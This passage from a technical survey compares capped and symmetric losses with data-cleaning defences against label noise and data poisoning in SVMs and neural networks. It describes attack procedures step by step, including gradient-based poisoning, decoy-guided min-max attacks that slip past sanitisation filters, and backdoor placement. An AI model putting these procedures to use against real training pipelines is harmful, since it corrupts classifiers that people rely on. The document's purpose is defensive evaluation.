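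The condition also limits a point's pull on w to at most 2√λ, however far away the point lies, because γ‖x‖² cannot exceed 1 for any point. In these doubled units the limit is 2.83, whereas the poisoned point's pull under the hinge loss is 40. If the poisoned point is moved to x = 1,000, with new values of γ, the solution stays at w = 1 and the bound falls only to about 2.77.

The relaxation's weakness is that one limit covers all the training points. With D features, the sum of γ‖x‖² over these points cannot exceed D, so the average γ shrinks as more data are added. For 1,000 points with ten features, each point having length √10, the average γ is at most 0.001. At that value, a point on the boundary contributes about 0.09 to the bound instead of 2, and its loss reaches the cap only at a score below −43. The relaxation may still give a good classifier, but a certificate built on it can be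 loose when there are many points per feature.

Cepeda and colleagues report that their classifier is competitive with the hinge-loss SVM on data without outliers and outperforms it when outliers are present. The later *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* extends the approach to a broader family of quadratic problems, including the 0/1-loss SVM, in which each penalty jumps from zero to a fixed amount.

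### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Problem | Training points and features | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2011 | capped losses, mixed-integer program | 1,425 instances | 10 min limit | 39% solved, average gap above 70% on the rest |
| Cepeda and colleagues, 2024 | 0/1 loss, single M | 100 points, 3 features | 10 min limit | not solved |
| Baldomero-Naranjo and colleagues, 2020 | ramp loss, squared norm, tightened M | 160 points, 10 features | 2 h limit | 0 of 10 solved, gaps 28–55% |
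| Baldomero-Naranjo and colleagues, 2020 | ramp loss, squared norm, tightened M | 569 points, 30 features; 683 points, 9 features | at most 411 s | 10 of 10 solved |
| Baldomero-Naranjo and colleagues, 2020 | ramp loss, ℓ1 norm, tightened M | 5,000 points, 22 features | 166 s to 72 min where solved | 3 of 5 solved |
| Yu and colleagues, 2010 | capped regression, relaxation | 200 points, 5 features | no time reported | average gaps 0.1–1.7% |

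The fairest comparisons come from Baldomero-Naranjo and colleagues, who ran tightened and untightened formulations on the same Xeon machine, with the same data and solver. Better values of M made more problems solvable without any improvement in hardware. Comparing their results with Brooks's is less informative because the two studies are nine years apart and the later solver had twelve times as long. The ℓ1 results concern a different classifier, so they do not show that the standard ramp-loss SVM can be trained exactly on 5,000 points. The small gaps in the regression results also do not show that relaxed clipping would beat branch and bound on an SVM.

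### From a certified gap to a guarantee

The earlier robustness bound says that k poisoned points raise the clean-data objective by at most Ck(1 − s) + d. Solvers usually report a relative gap g = (V − L)/V, and this translates directly. The lower bound L cannot exceed the minimum on the poisoned data, which is at most G(w\*) + Ck(1 − s), where G(w\*) is the best clean-data objective. Since V = L/(1 − g), the clean-data objective of the returned classifier satisfies

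G(ŵ) ≤ V ≤ (G(w\*) + Ck(1 − s)) / (1 − g).

With the same 1,000 clean points, C = 1, a best clean-data objective of 60 and 30 poisoned points, but a cap of 2, an exact solution misclassifies at most 120 clean points. An optimality gap of 5% raises this limit to 126, a gap of 28% to 166, a gap of 55% to 266 and a gap of 70% to 400. The average gap on Brooks's unsolved instances exceeded 70%. The argument does not depend on the norm of w, so an ℓ1 classifier has the same guarantee in terms of its own objective.

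A high V could mean either a bad local minimum or overlapping classes, and L helps to tell them apart. If L is close to V, no other classifier fits the poisoned data much better, so the defender should look at the data or the features. If L is much lower than V, the solver may have stopped at a bad solution, and more computation or another starting point may help.

The classifier and the lower bound L can come from different solvers. A defender could find the classifier quickly by running CCCP from a trusted start, then compute L with a relaxation or a few hours of branch and bound, provided both steps use the same loss and the same C. Branch and bound can also use the CCCP result as its first V, which shrinks every M before the search begins.

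Baldomero-Naranjo and colleagues fully certified the optimum of a linear ramp-loss SVM with the standard norm in under seven minutes on two well-separated datasets of 569 and 683 points. Two hours were not enough for 160 overlapping points with ten features. With the ℓ1 norm, full certification for 5,000 points took between 3 and 72 minutes at three of the five values of C. A mail filter that retrains daily on a few hundred checked messages could use this method if spam and legitimate mail are easy to tell apart. These timings don't show that it would be practical for a filter that learns from hundreds of thousands of messages.

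## Experiments with random outliers and flipped labels

Researchers usually test capped losses by corrupting a known share of the training data at random, training classifiers with several losses and comparing their accuracy on clean test data. Some experiments flip labels and others distort feature values. For SVMs, the cap gives modest gains, and part of the gains in some studies probably comes from how the researchers chose the settings. For neural networks, the gains are much larger, but the cap has a different drawback.

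### Flipping labels in one class

Kanamori and colleagues compared a hinge-loss SVM, a ramp-loss SVM with its loss capped at 1, and their own trimmed SVM on five real datasets with 104 to 2,000 training points. They flipped the labels of randomly chosen positive points, up to 15% of the training set. They tuned every method by five-fold cross-validation on the corrupted data, as a defender would have to, and averaged the test errors over 30 repetitions. The table shows the errors when 10% of the training labels were wrong.

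| Dataset | Share of positives flipped | Linear kernel: hinge | Linear kernel: ramp | Linear kernel: trimmed | RBF kernel: hinge | RBF kernel: ramp | RBF kernel: trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 21% | 31.4% | 30.6% | 29.7% | 25.9% | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Breast cancer | 29% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Diabetes | 29% | 33.0% | 29.9% | 28.0% | 31.5% | 29.3% | 30.2% |
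| Spam | 25% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| Satellite | 43% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 13.7% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The ramp loss clearly beats the hinge loss on breast cancer and diabetes with the linear kernel, by about three times the standard error if the 30 repetitions are treated as independent. The difference is small enough to be noise on spam with either kernel and on sonar with the linear kernel. There is no difference on satellite with the linear kernel.

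Kanamori and colleagues found that the kernel did not affect how the methods ranked. This makes sense for flipped labels, because flipping a label does not move the point, so the point gains no leverage that a bounded kernel could remove. Brooks tested outliers in simulated and real data and found that capped losses had an advantage over the hinge loss with the linear kernel, which gives distant points the most leverage.

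The trimmed SVM was significantly better than the runner-up in eight of the 28 combinations of dataset, kernel and nonzero noise rate, compared with one for the ramp loss and none for the hinge loss. But this lead depended on careful tuning. When Kanamori and colleagues replaced cross-validation with a single validation set, the trimmed SVM no longer reliably beat the others. The ramp loss was also at a disadvantage because about 25 candidate values of C were spread over fourteen orders of magnitude.

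Tuning also multiplies training time. Each classifier in this experiment took about 120 training runs, which is feasible with a local solver. With an exact solver that needs two hours per run, the same search would take ten days.

No loss was accurate on every dataset at the highest noise rate. On the diabetes data, with 15% of labels flipped and a linear kernel, the three methods had error rates between 33.8% and 35.1%. Labelling every patient negative would give an error rate of about 34.9%.

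### Two newer bounded losses

*Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* reports an experiment in which up to 10% of the labels in each class were flipped. On breast cancer data, 10% flips lowered the accuracy of the hinge loss from 96.9% to 87.3%, of the ramp loss from 96.4% to 87.9%, and of the paper's new loss from 97.2% to 88.3%. The new loss was still the most accurate, but all three fell by roughly the noise rate, which is suspicious. If the test labels had also been flipped, a hinge-loss classifier unharmed by the noise would have scored 87.5%. The same calculation for the second dataset, of credit applications, gives 78.4%, and the hinge and ramp losses both scored 78.55%. The experiment probably measured noise in the test labels more than damage to the classifiers.

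The timings from the same work conflict with those of Collobert and colleagues, whose ramp-loss training took less than twice as long as an ordinary SVM's. On a version of the Adult data with 32,561 training points, the hinge-loss SVM took 75 seconds and reached 85.0% accuracy, the ramp loss with CCCP took 1,714 seconds and reached 84.4%, and the new loss took 7.4 seconds and reached 85.0%. The newer comparison used LIBSVM, a highly optimised library, for the hinge loss, so the software probably explains more of the gap than the ramp loss does.

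Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2023), in *RoBoSS*, propose a smooth bounded loss. For a point with shortfall u = 1 − m above zero, it is

λ(1 − (au + 1)e^(−au)),

which rises from 0 towards the cap λ at a speed set by a. They corrupted 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the points in five datasets, either by flipping the label or by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by ten. All the SVMs used an RBF kernel. The table gives average accuracies over the datasets and corruption rates. The pinball loss is a variant of the hinge loss that also penalises points with scores above 1, and the wave loss is another smooth bounded loss.

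| Loss | Bounded | Accuracy with outliers | Accuracy with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | no | 71.35% | 70.49% |
| Pinball | no | 72.75% | 71.65% |
| Wave | yes | 75.07% | 72.47% |
| RoBoSS | yes | 76.67% | 71.67% |

With flipped labels, RoBoSS does no better than the unbounded pinball loss. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that penalising correctly classified points, as the pinball and wave losses both do, helps against label noise.

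RoBoSS had a larger lead with outliers, 5.3 points, but over three quarters of it comes from one dataset, ionosphere, where RoBoSS scored 87.8% and the hinge loss 67.4%. The outliers seem to have done little damage, since the hinge loss averaged 70.8% over the five datasets with 5% outliers and 71.1% with 30%. RoBoSS also led by 3.2 points on 79 datasets with no added corruption, so much of its advantage may have nothing to do with outliers.

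The tuning favoured RoBoSS too. Akhtar and colleagues tried 169 combinations of settings for the hinge loss and 172,380 for RoBoSS, and reported the best average accuracy on the test folds for each. Choosing from a thousand times as many results raises the reported accuracy even if the loss is no better. Some folds also seem to have contained only one class. On the clean Musk2 dataset, the hinge loss averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 44.72 over five folds, which is exactly what four folds at 100% and one at 0% would give.

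Akhtar and colleagues report average training times of 0.0012 seconds for RoBoSS and 0.13 seconds for the hinge loss. These times cover only training with the final settings. The RoBoSS solver used small batches of at most 32 points. At those speeds, the full search over settings would take about nine times as long for RoBoSS as for the hinge loss.

### When random flips cancel out

A property called symmetry explains why some losses tolerate random label noise. A loss L is symmetric for two classes if L(m) + L(−m) equals the same constant A at every margin score m. If each label flips with probability η, the expected loss of a point with true score m is

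(1 − η)L(m) + ηL(−m) = (1 − 2η)L(m) + ηA.

If η is below one half, the noise only scales the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the same classifier minimises it. The table shows the sum L(m) + L(−m) for four losses.

| Score m | Hinge loss | Ramp loss, cap 2 | Ramp loss, cap 1 | Linear loss, 1 − m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
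| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The ramp loss with a cap of 2 is symmetric, meaning that a point's losses under the two possible labels add up to a constant. In an SVM, flipping a random fraction η of the labels therefore has the same effect on average as multiplying C by 1 − 2η, which is 0.7 for 15% flips. The hinge loss is not symmetric. Under label noise it adds a penalty for every point with a score above 1 or below −1, and the penalty grows as the score moves further outside that range. The ramp loss with a cap of 1 is not symmetric, but the sum of its losses under the two labels stays between 1 and 2.

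The result requires both classes to have the same flip rate, but Kanamori and colleagues flipped only positives. If a share q of the positives changes label, a ramp loss with a cap of 2 gives the positive class 1 − 2q times its normal weight and leaves the negative class unchanged. On the breast cancer data, flipping 15% of the training set meant flipping 43% of the positives, which would reduce their weight to about 0.13 times normal. This calculation is only a guide because the ramp loss in that experiment had a cap of 1. A similar shift could still explain why the ramp loss's error with a linear kernel rose from 3.5% without noise to 12.0%.

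### Why neural networks pay a different price

Capping the loss slows a neural network's learning and sometimes lowers its accuracy, but it is not what makes the problem non-convex, since training a neural network is non-convex under any loss.

If a classification network gives the labelled class probability u, the standard cross-entropy loss is −log u, which grows without limit as u approaches zero. A wrongly labelled example often has a low u, so it can have a large influence on training. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 2(1 − u), which never exceeds 2.

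For K classes, a loss is symmetric if its values over all K labels add up to a constant. The predicted probabilities add up to 1, so the sum for MAE is always 2K − 2. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, credit Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2015) and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) with the proof that symmetric losses tolerate label noise. If a label changes with probability η and every wrong class is equally likely, the expected loss is the clean loss multiplied by 1 − ηK/(K − 1), plus a constant. With ten classes, the multiplier is positive for any noise rate below 90%. At 80% it is 1/9, so the same classifier still minimises the expected loss, but the differences in loss between classifiers are only a ninth as large as with clean labels.

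Networks trained with MAE learn slowly from hard examples. The network calculates u, the probability of the labelled class, from raw scores with the softmax function. When the raw score of the labelled class rises, cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1 − u and MAE at a rate of 2u(1 − u). An untrained network with 100 classes starts with u near 0.01, where the rates are about 0.99 and 0.02. An example that the network gets badly wrong therefore has almost no effect under MAE, whether it is mislabelled or just difficult, much like an example on the flat part of the ramp loss. With two classes, MAE is twice the smooth bounded loss 1/(1 + e^(m/σ)) from the earlier proof about flipped labels, with σ = 1.

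As a result, the network underfits, meaning that it fails to learn even what it could from the clean labels. Wang and colleagues measured this with normalised cross-entropy, another symmetric loss, which divides the cross-entropy for the given label by the sum over all labels. They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and spread wrong labels evenly over the other classes. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after the last training round, averaged over three runs. Generalised cross-entropy is a bounded compromise between cross-entropy and MAE, and variation cross-entropy is one of Wang and colleagues' new losses.

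| Loss | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.0% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Normalised cross-entropy | – | 25.4% | 20.3% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.1% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 46.3% | 19.8% |
| Variation cross-entropy | – | 65.4% | 60.4% | 49.7% | 33.0% |
| Normalised + variation cross-entropy | 72.5% | 69.3% | 64.8% | 57.6% | 30.2% |

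With 20% noise, the symmetric loss reaches less than half the accuracy of cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy handles noise far better, but is seven points less accurate than cross-entropy when all the labels are correct. The drop in accuracy is smaller with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, normalised cross-entropy scored 73.2% with 20% noise, close to the 75.3% of cross-entropy. With 80% noise, it scored 41.2%, compared with 19.0% for cross-entropy.

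### Reducing the price

Variation cross-entropy is −log(u + a) for some positive a. Its slope has magnitude 1/(u + a), which stays finite when u is zero. Wang and colleagues define the variation ratio of a loss as its steepest slope divided by its shallowest. The ratio is infinite for cross-entropy, 1 for MAE and (1 + a)/a for variation cross-entropy.

They prove that a loss tolerates noise if, for every example, this ratio is no larger than the probability of the correct label divided by the probability of the most likely wrong label. In that case, moving some predicted probability from a wrong class to the correct one never raises the expected loss, because the correct label is frequent enough to make up for any difference in slope. With ten classes and 80% evenly spread noise, the correct label has probability 0.2 and each wrong label has probability 0.089, so the ratio can be as high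 as 2.25. Any a of at least 0.8 meets this condition. The loss can therefore respond more strongly to hard examples than MAE does and still be guaranteed to tolerate the noise.

Wang and colleagues find that too small a ratio weakens the network's ability to fit the data, so the choice of *a* still involves a trade-off. Their combined loss nevertheless scored slightly higher than cross-entropy on clean CIFAR-100 labels, so a bounded loss need not cause underfitting. They also say that replacing cross-entropy with their loss requires no extra computation.

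These guarantees concern the classifier with the lowest expected loss, but a large network can memorise individual training labels. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) tracked accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 with two earlier robust losses and several kinds of noise. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but in several cases it then levelled off or fell as the network began to fit wrong labels.

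Hu and Ma's remedy combines two losses. The first is a simple loss for the given label minus τ/(K − 1) times the sum of the same loss over the other K − 1 labels. When τ is 1, the values of this first loss over all K labels sum to zero, so it is symmetric even if the simple loss is not. The second loss compares the given label with each of the others in pairs. Hu and Ma suspect that mislabelled images of one class share the features that a network memorises, even when their wrong labels differ, and the paired comparisons are meant to counter this. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with real annotators' mistakes, networks trained with the combined loss were more accurate than those trained with either part alone.

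### From random errors to chosen ones

Random corruption overestimates how well a loss will perform under poisoning. As in the earlier spiral experiment, failures such as the one on the diabetes data with 15% of labels flipped are therefore more informative to a defender than successes.

The spread of the results suggests how much an attacker might gain by choosing the corruption carefully instead of at random. On the spam data with 10% flips and a linear kernel, the hinge loss had an average error of 16.6% with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, compared with 15.2% and 2.0 points for the ramp loss. The averages are close, but two standard deviations above them the errors are about 30% for the hinge loss and 19% for the ramp loss. Capping the loss may therefore protect more against unlucky draws than the averages suggest, although some of the spread comes from the different training and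 test splits. On the breast cancer data with the RBF kernel, however, the ramp loss had the larger spread, 2.5 points against 0.8.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of their combined loss over cross-entropy depended on the pattern of label errors. With 40% evenly spread noise, it beat cross-entropy by 29 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on CIFAR-100. They also tested noise whose rate and direction depend on the class, which is closer to what an attacker might choose. With 40% noise of this kind, the lead shrank to 5 and 10 points. Generalised cross-entropy, although bounded, scored 69.1% on CIFAR-10, below ordinary cross-entropy's 73.7%. On Clothing1M, a set of a million images with naturally occurring label errors, variation cross-entropy scored 70.0% and cross-entropy 68.1%.

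A loss can tolerate random flips without being capped. The linear loss 1 − m is convex and exactly symmetric, so evenly spread flips leave its best classifier pointing in the same direction on average. But a point's influence on the fit never shrinks, whatever its score. In the eleven-point example, this gives w = 10 − 20 = −10, which misclassifies all ten clean points. Moving the poisoned point further out makes w more negative without limit. A loss can therefore pass every test with evenly spread random flips and still give one well-placed point unlimited influence.

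## Experiments with deliberate poisoning

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) treats poisoning as an optimisation problem and shows how to search for a single training point that harms an SVM as much as possible. This attack led to the 2014 question about bounded losses.

### Moving one point uphill

The attacker has a copy of the training set and a separate validation set, and proceeds as follows:

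1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included, and add up the hinge loss on the validation set.
3. Work out which small change to the point's features would raise that loss fastest, and make the change.
4. Retrain, and repeat from step 3 until the loss stops rising.

Step 3 is the difficult one, because the point affects the validation loss only through the retrained classifier. Biggio and colleagues use the conditions that any SVM solution satisfies. As the point moves, support vectors with a score of exactly 1 must keep that score, and the coefficients of the two classes must still balance. For a tiny movement, these conditions are linear equations, and solving them gives the change in every coefficient and in b. The equations no longer hold once a training point crosses the edge of the margin, so the attack takes very small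 steps.

With a linear kernel, the validation loss can keep rising as the poisoning point moves away, so the attack needs a limit on the feature values. In a test with two features, each limited to values between −4 and 4, the point moved to a corner of the permitted square. With an RBF kernel, it stopped at a local maximum of the validation loss. This fits the earlier account of leverage, in which a bounded kernel removes most of what an attacker gains by moving a point far away.

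The main experiment used pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0), a linear SVM with C = 1, 100 training images and 500 validation images. Each of the 784 pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. In the runs mentioned earlier, one added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The 2012 paper calls these "exemplary runs", and the 2014 account by Biggio and colleagues explains that each was the best of five attempts from different starting images. In repeated runs without restarts, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error.

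Both figures matter to a defender. An attacker with a validation set can restart as often as they like and keep the best result, so the single-point figure reflects a real threat. But with only 100 training images and 784 features, one image has far more influence than it would in a large dataset, and the results varied a lot between runs.

The formula for step 3 multiplies every term by the attack point's own coefficient α, so the attack has no direction to follow when α is zero. With the hinge loss, α is zero only if the point's score is 1 or more, but with the ramp loss it is also zero if the score is below s. If someone ran this attack unchanged on a ramp-loss SVM, a point with a score below s would stop moving because the attack had lost its gradient. The tester might conclude that the cap had worked, even though a point with a score just above s would still have its full influence on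 the model.

### Poison that passes data cleaning

Data cleaning, or sanitisation, removes suspicious points before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested it against attackers who knew about it. Their defender trained a linear hinge-loss SVM after discarding the most anomalous 5% of each class. They tried five measures of anomaly:

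- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from the centre of the class along the line joining the two class centres
- distance from a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the data
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour
- hinge loss under a classifier trained on all the data.

The attacker knew the clean training set, the test set and the training method, and could add at most 3% as many points as there were in the clean data.

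An attacker can easily fool measures based on a point's neighbours by placing many poisoned points in the same spot. This does not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that if the permitted region for each class is convex, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any hinge-loss classifier that a more varied set could. The attacker can add a little noise to the copies to hide them from a search for duplicates.

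To pass the loss filter, the attacker first chooses a bad classifier for the defender to learn, called the decoy. It can find one by taking test examples that the clean classifier handles badly, flipping their labels, adding several copies to the clean data and training on the mixture. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that make the defender's training end near the decoy. In the min-max attack, it repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss under the current classifier, choosing only from permitted points whose hinge loss under the decoy is at most 0.25. If the attack succeeds, the defender's classifier resembles the decoy, so the poisoned points have low loss under it.

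Koh and colleagues compared three attacks and scored each by its result against the defence most effective against it. The influence attack is an improved version of the 2012 method, and the KKT attack solves directly for points that make the decoy optimal. The table gives test errors with 3% poison. The Enron emails are those used in the Sever experiments, and the IMDB data are 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 features.

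| Attack | Enron (3% without poison) | IMDB (12% without poison) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The decoy made a large difference. An older version of the min-max attack, without the limit on loss, raised the Enron error to only 10.0% against the loss filter. Its poisoned points fitted the trained classifier badly, so the filter caught them.

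Other datasets were less vulnerable. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error from 1% to 8% on images of dogs and fish, and had no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text data are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate.

Stronger regularisation (a smaller C) did not help. Against the filter based on distance from the class centre, it generally increased the test error, because the SVM became less able to fit the poisoned and the clean emails at once. This is compatible with the earlier proof that a smaller C limits how far poisoned points can move the classifier's outputs. A smaller C also shrinks the outputs, so a smaller movement may be enough to reverse their sign.

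The attacks were more fragile when the attacker was wrong about the training method. If the defender used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, or stopped after one pass of gradient descent, all three attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter significantly reduced the damage. Keeping the training method secret is not a reliable defence, and Koh and colleagues advise attackers to leave a wider safety margin below the filter's threshold.

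### A bounded loss against data cleaning

After their hardness proof, Ding and colleagues ran the most direct test of a bounded loss under attack, comparing data cleaning with an SVM trained on the rescaled hinge loss. This loss rises with the hinge loss and then levels off gradually, so it is bounded like the ramp loss but has no sharp corner where the ramp loss reaches its cap. They ran a local solver for 3 or 10 rounds, each of which trains a weighted hinge-loss SVM that gives less weight to points that fit badly.

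Ding and colleagues used the min-max attack and ALFA, which chooses labels to flip so as to increase the difference between the classifiers trained with and without the flips. The poison made up 4–10% of the data. They used one synthetic dataset and three real ones with 1,520 to 8,124 points each. They tested linear and RBF kernels and repeated every experiment 20 times.

DBSCAN, a clustering method, was the best defence in most settings. It links points that have enough neighbours within a chosen radius, and the defender keeps only the largest cluster in each class. On the synthetic data, accuracy with DBSCAN was much more stable than with the other defences as the share of poison rose, and on the real data it stayed considerably higher. Ding and colleagues give the accuracies only as plots, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any difference. They do not discuss whether the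 rescaled hinge loss did better than the ordinary one.

They report F1 scores for how well the filters identified poison in the mushroom data. The F1 score combines the share of removed points that were poisoned with the share of poisoned points that were removed.

| Filter | ALFA, 4% poison | ALFA, 10% poison | Min-max, 4% poison | Min-max, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
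| Distance from class centre | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Loss | 0.11 | below 0.1 | 0.14 | below 0.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 0.17 | below 0.1 |

Ding and colleagues tuned the radius until DBSCAN removed exactly as many points as the attacker had added, a number that a real defender would not know. This makes the F1 score equal to the share of poisoned points that the filter found. DBSCAN therefore missed 28% of the poison at the 4% level and about 14% at the 10% level. In both cases, the remaining poison equalled between 1.1% and 1.4% of the clean data, which may explain why DBSCAN's accuracy was so stable.

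The loss filter's low scores support the warning from the Sever experiments about local ramp-loss solvers. Few of the worst-fitting points were poisoned, even though the attacker had not adapted to a bounded loss.

DBSCAN has its own weaknesses. Ding and colleagues prove that it recovers the clean data exactly if the clean points densely fill a connected region and every poisoned point lies further than some distance δ from that region. The number of clean points required grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. If the region is ten times as wide as δ, the proof requires more than a million points in three dimensions and more than 10²⁰ in ten. They consider this bound probably too conservative, because it guarantees the removal of every poisoned point. The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker can place points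 inside the region or in a chain leading out of it.

Laishram and Phoha proposed this kind of filter in *Curie* (2016), but tested it only against the 2012 attack. Koh and colleagues doubt that better anomaly detection can solve the problem. They say that for many natural distributions, including Gaussian ones, even a perfect model of the clean data would not stop an attacker from substantially skewing the statistics.

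### What an attacker could do about the cap

A brief search found no attack designed for the ramp loss, and no experiment that tests a ramp-loss SVM against an attacker who knows which loss it uses. The 2014 question therefore still lacks a direct answer, though the existing attacks and the earlier proofs suggest what such an attacker would try.

A poisoned point keeps its influence on a good classifier w only if its score under w is at least s. The score depends only on how far the point lies along w, so the attacker can still move it any distance at right angles to w. Data with thousands of features have many such directions.

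In the two-feature backdoor example, the concave-convex procedure (CCCP) ignored the poisoned point at (1, 20) when it started from the trusted classifier w = (1, 0). Now suppose the attacker moves that point to (−0.1, 20), while the ten clean points stay at (1, 0).

| | Point at (1, 20) | Point at (−0.1, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the trusted classifier | −1 | 0.1 |
| Ramp loss there, cap 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
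| CCCP result from the trusted start | w = (1, 0) | w = (1, −0.045) |
| Output for a positive example at (1, 25) | 1 | −0.125 |

The trusted start no longer helps. An exact solver does not help either, because the ramp objective is lower at the new solution (about 0.501) than at w = (1, 0), where it is 1.4. The training objective on the clean points rises by only about 0.001.

However, the poisoned point does little harm on ordinary inputs. Once the second weight reaches −0.045, the point has a score of 1 and stops moving the classifier. For an input whose second feature is between −1 and 1, the output changes by at most 0.045. The attacker could turn the classifier further with points closer to the clean data, but would need enough of them to outweigh the clean points. The cap therefore still lets an attacker create a backdoor with a single point, but makes it harder to raise the error on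 ordinary inputs.

Koh and colleagues describe how attackers plant backdoors in image classifiers. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a bright sticker or a particular type of sunglasses, to training images from one class, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. In the work they cite, the attacker doesn't need to know the model. The label on a poisoned image may also look right to a person. If the model fits such an image well, the cap on the loss has no effect, as in the two-feature example.

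The decoy attacks raise a different problem. In the min-max attack, the poisoned points have a hinge loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy, far below a cap of 1. If the attack succeeds against the hinge loss, CCCP starts from a classifier that fits the poison well and puts many clean emails on the wrong side of the boundary. With s = 0, CCCP would then discard those clean emails and keep the poison, as in the eleven-point example but on a larger scale. Koh and colleagues suggested bounded losses as a stronger defence and warned that an attacker "could try to push the learner towards a bad local minimum", but they did not test such a loss.

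An exact solver would resist these attacks much better. By the earlier bound, poison equal to 3% of the clean data can raise the average clean-data objective by at most 0.03 if the cap is 1. Koh and colleagues similarly calculate that if a defender directly minimises the number of training errors, an attacker who controls a share ε of the data can add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error rate on the clean training data, or 3.1 percentage points for ε = 3%.

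The calculation about training errors may give little assurance on the Enron data, though, because there are more features than training emails. A linear classifier may be able to fit every label, including the poisoned ones, and still do badly on new mail. A ramp-loss SVM also penalises large weights, which counts against such a solution. But none of the exact solvers discussed earlier came close to handling 4,137 points with 5,116 features under the standard norm.

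### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can only change labels cannot change a point's leverage, and Koh and colleagues found a label-flipping attack much less effective against data cleaning than their own attacks. Whether capping the loss helps against label flipping depends on which points the attacker chooses to flip.

| Score under the clean classifier | Score after the flip | Pull under cap 1 | Pull under cap 2 |
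|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | none | none |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | none | full |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | full | full |

If the solver starts near the clean classifier, a cap of 1 removes the influence of every flipped point that this classifier had classified correctly. A cap of 2 removes the influence of only those that were also outside the margin. Neither cap helps if the attacker flips a point that the clean classifier already gets wrong, because the new label matches the classifier's prediction and lowers the loss. Koh and colleagues use such points to build their decoys.

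Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that the label flips with the largest hinge loss are easy to recognise, and that an attacker does more damage by targeting support vectors. Their defence, FLORAL, trains an SVM against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker flips the labels of a random selection of the points with the largest coefficients, and the SVM then takes one gradient step on the altered data. This training makes the SVM's boundary depend less on any small group of labels.

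They tested it on 2,000 artificial points in two crescent-shaped classes. The poisoned versions contained flipped labels on points far from a linear classifier's boundary. The table gives accuracy on clean test data at the end of training, averaged over five runs with an RBF kernel. Curie is Laishram and Phoha's clustering filter.

| Labels flipped | Hinge-loss SVM | Curie | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
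| none | 96.8% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 95.7% | 90.3% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 85.8% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 76.3% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 76.8% |

Clustering did much worse here than in Ding and colleagues' experiments. It reduced accuracy on clean data and beat the plain SVM at only two of the five levels of poisoning, even though Bal and colleagues had set its parameters to match the true share of flipped labels. Clustering depends on poisoned points lying apart from the rest of their class. When an attacker flips many labels in the same region, the flipped points may form a dense group.

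Bal and colleagues did not include a bounded loss in the comparison. This is unfortunate, because bounding the loss should work best against flips far from the boundary. The ordinary SVM lost 25 percentage points of accuracy at the highest level, so a bounded loss had plenty of room to do better.

Their other main experiment left less room for a defence to improve accuracy. They trained SVMs to classify IMDB reviews, using features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model. With 40% of the labels flipped, the ordinary SVM's accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 85.8%, and FLORAL reached 86.4%. RoBERTa itself, fine-tuned on the same poisoned labels, fell to 77.2%. The hinge loss can withstand many flipped labels without a cap if the features already separate the classes well and the kernel is bounded.

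### Certified limits on the damage

Experiments can only show that a defence works against the attacks that were tried, whereas a certificate is an upper bound on the damage that any attack of a given kind can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) compute such a bound in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* for a defender who removes all points outside a permitted region and then minimises a convex loss.

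If the attacker adds a share ε of poisoned points, then for any classifier w the defender's final training loss, averaged over the clean points, is at most

average clean loss of w + ε × the largest loss of any permitted point under w.

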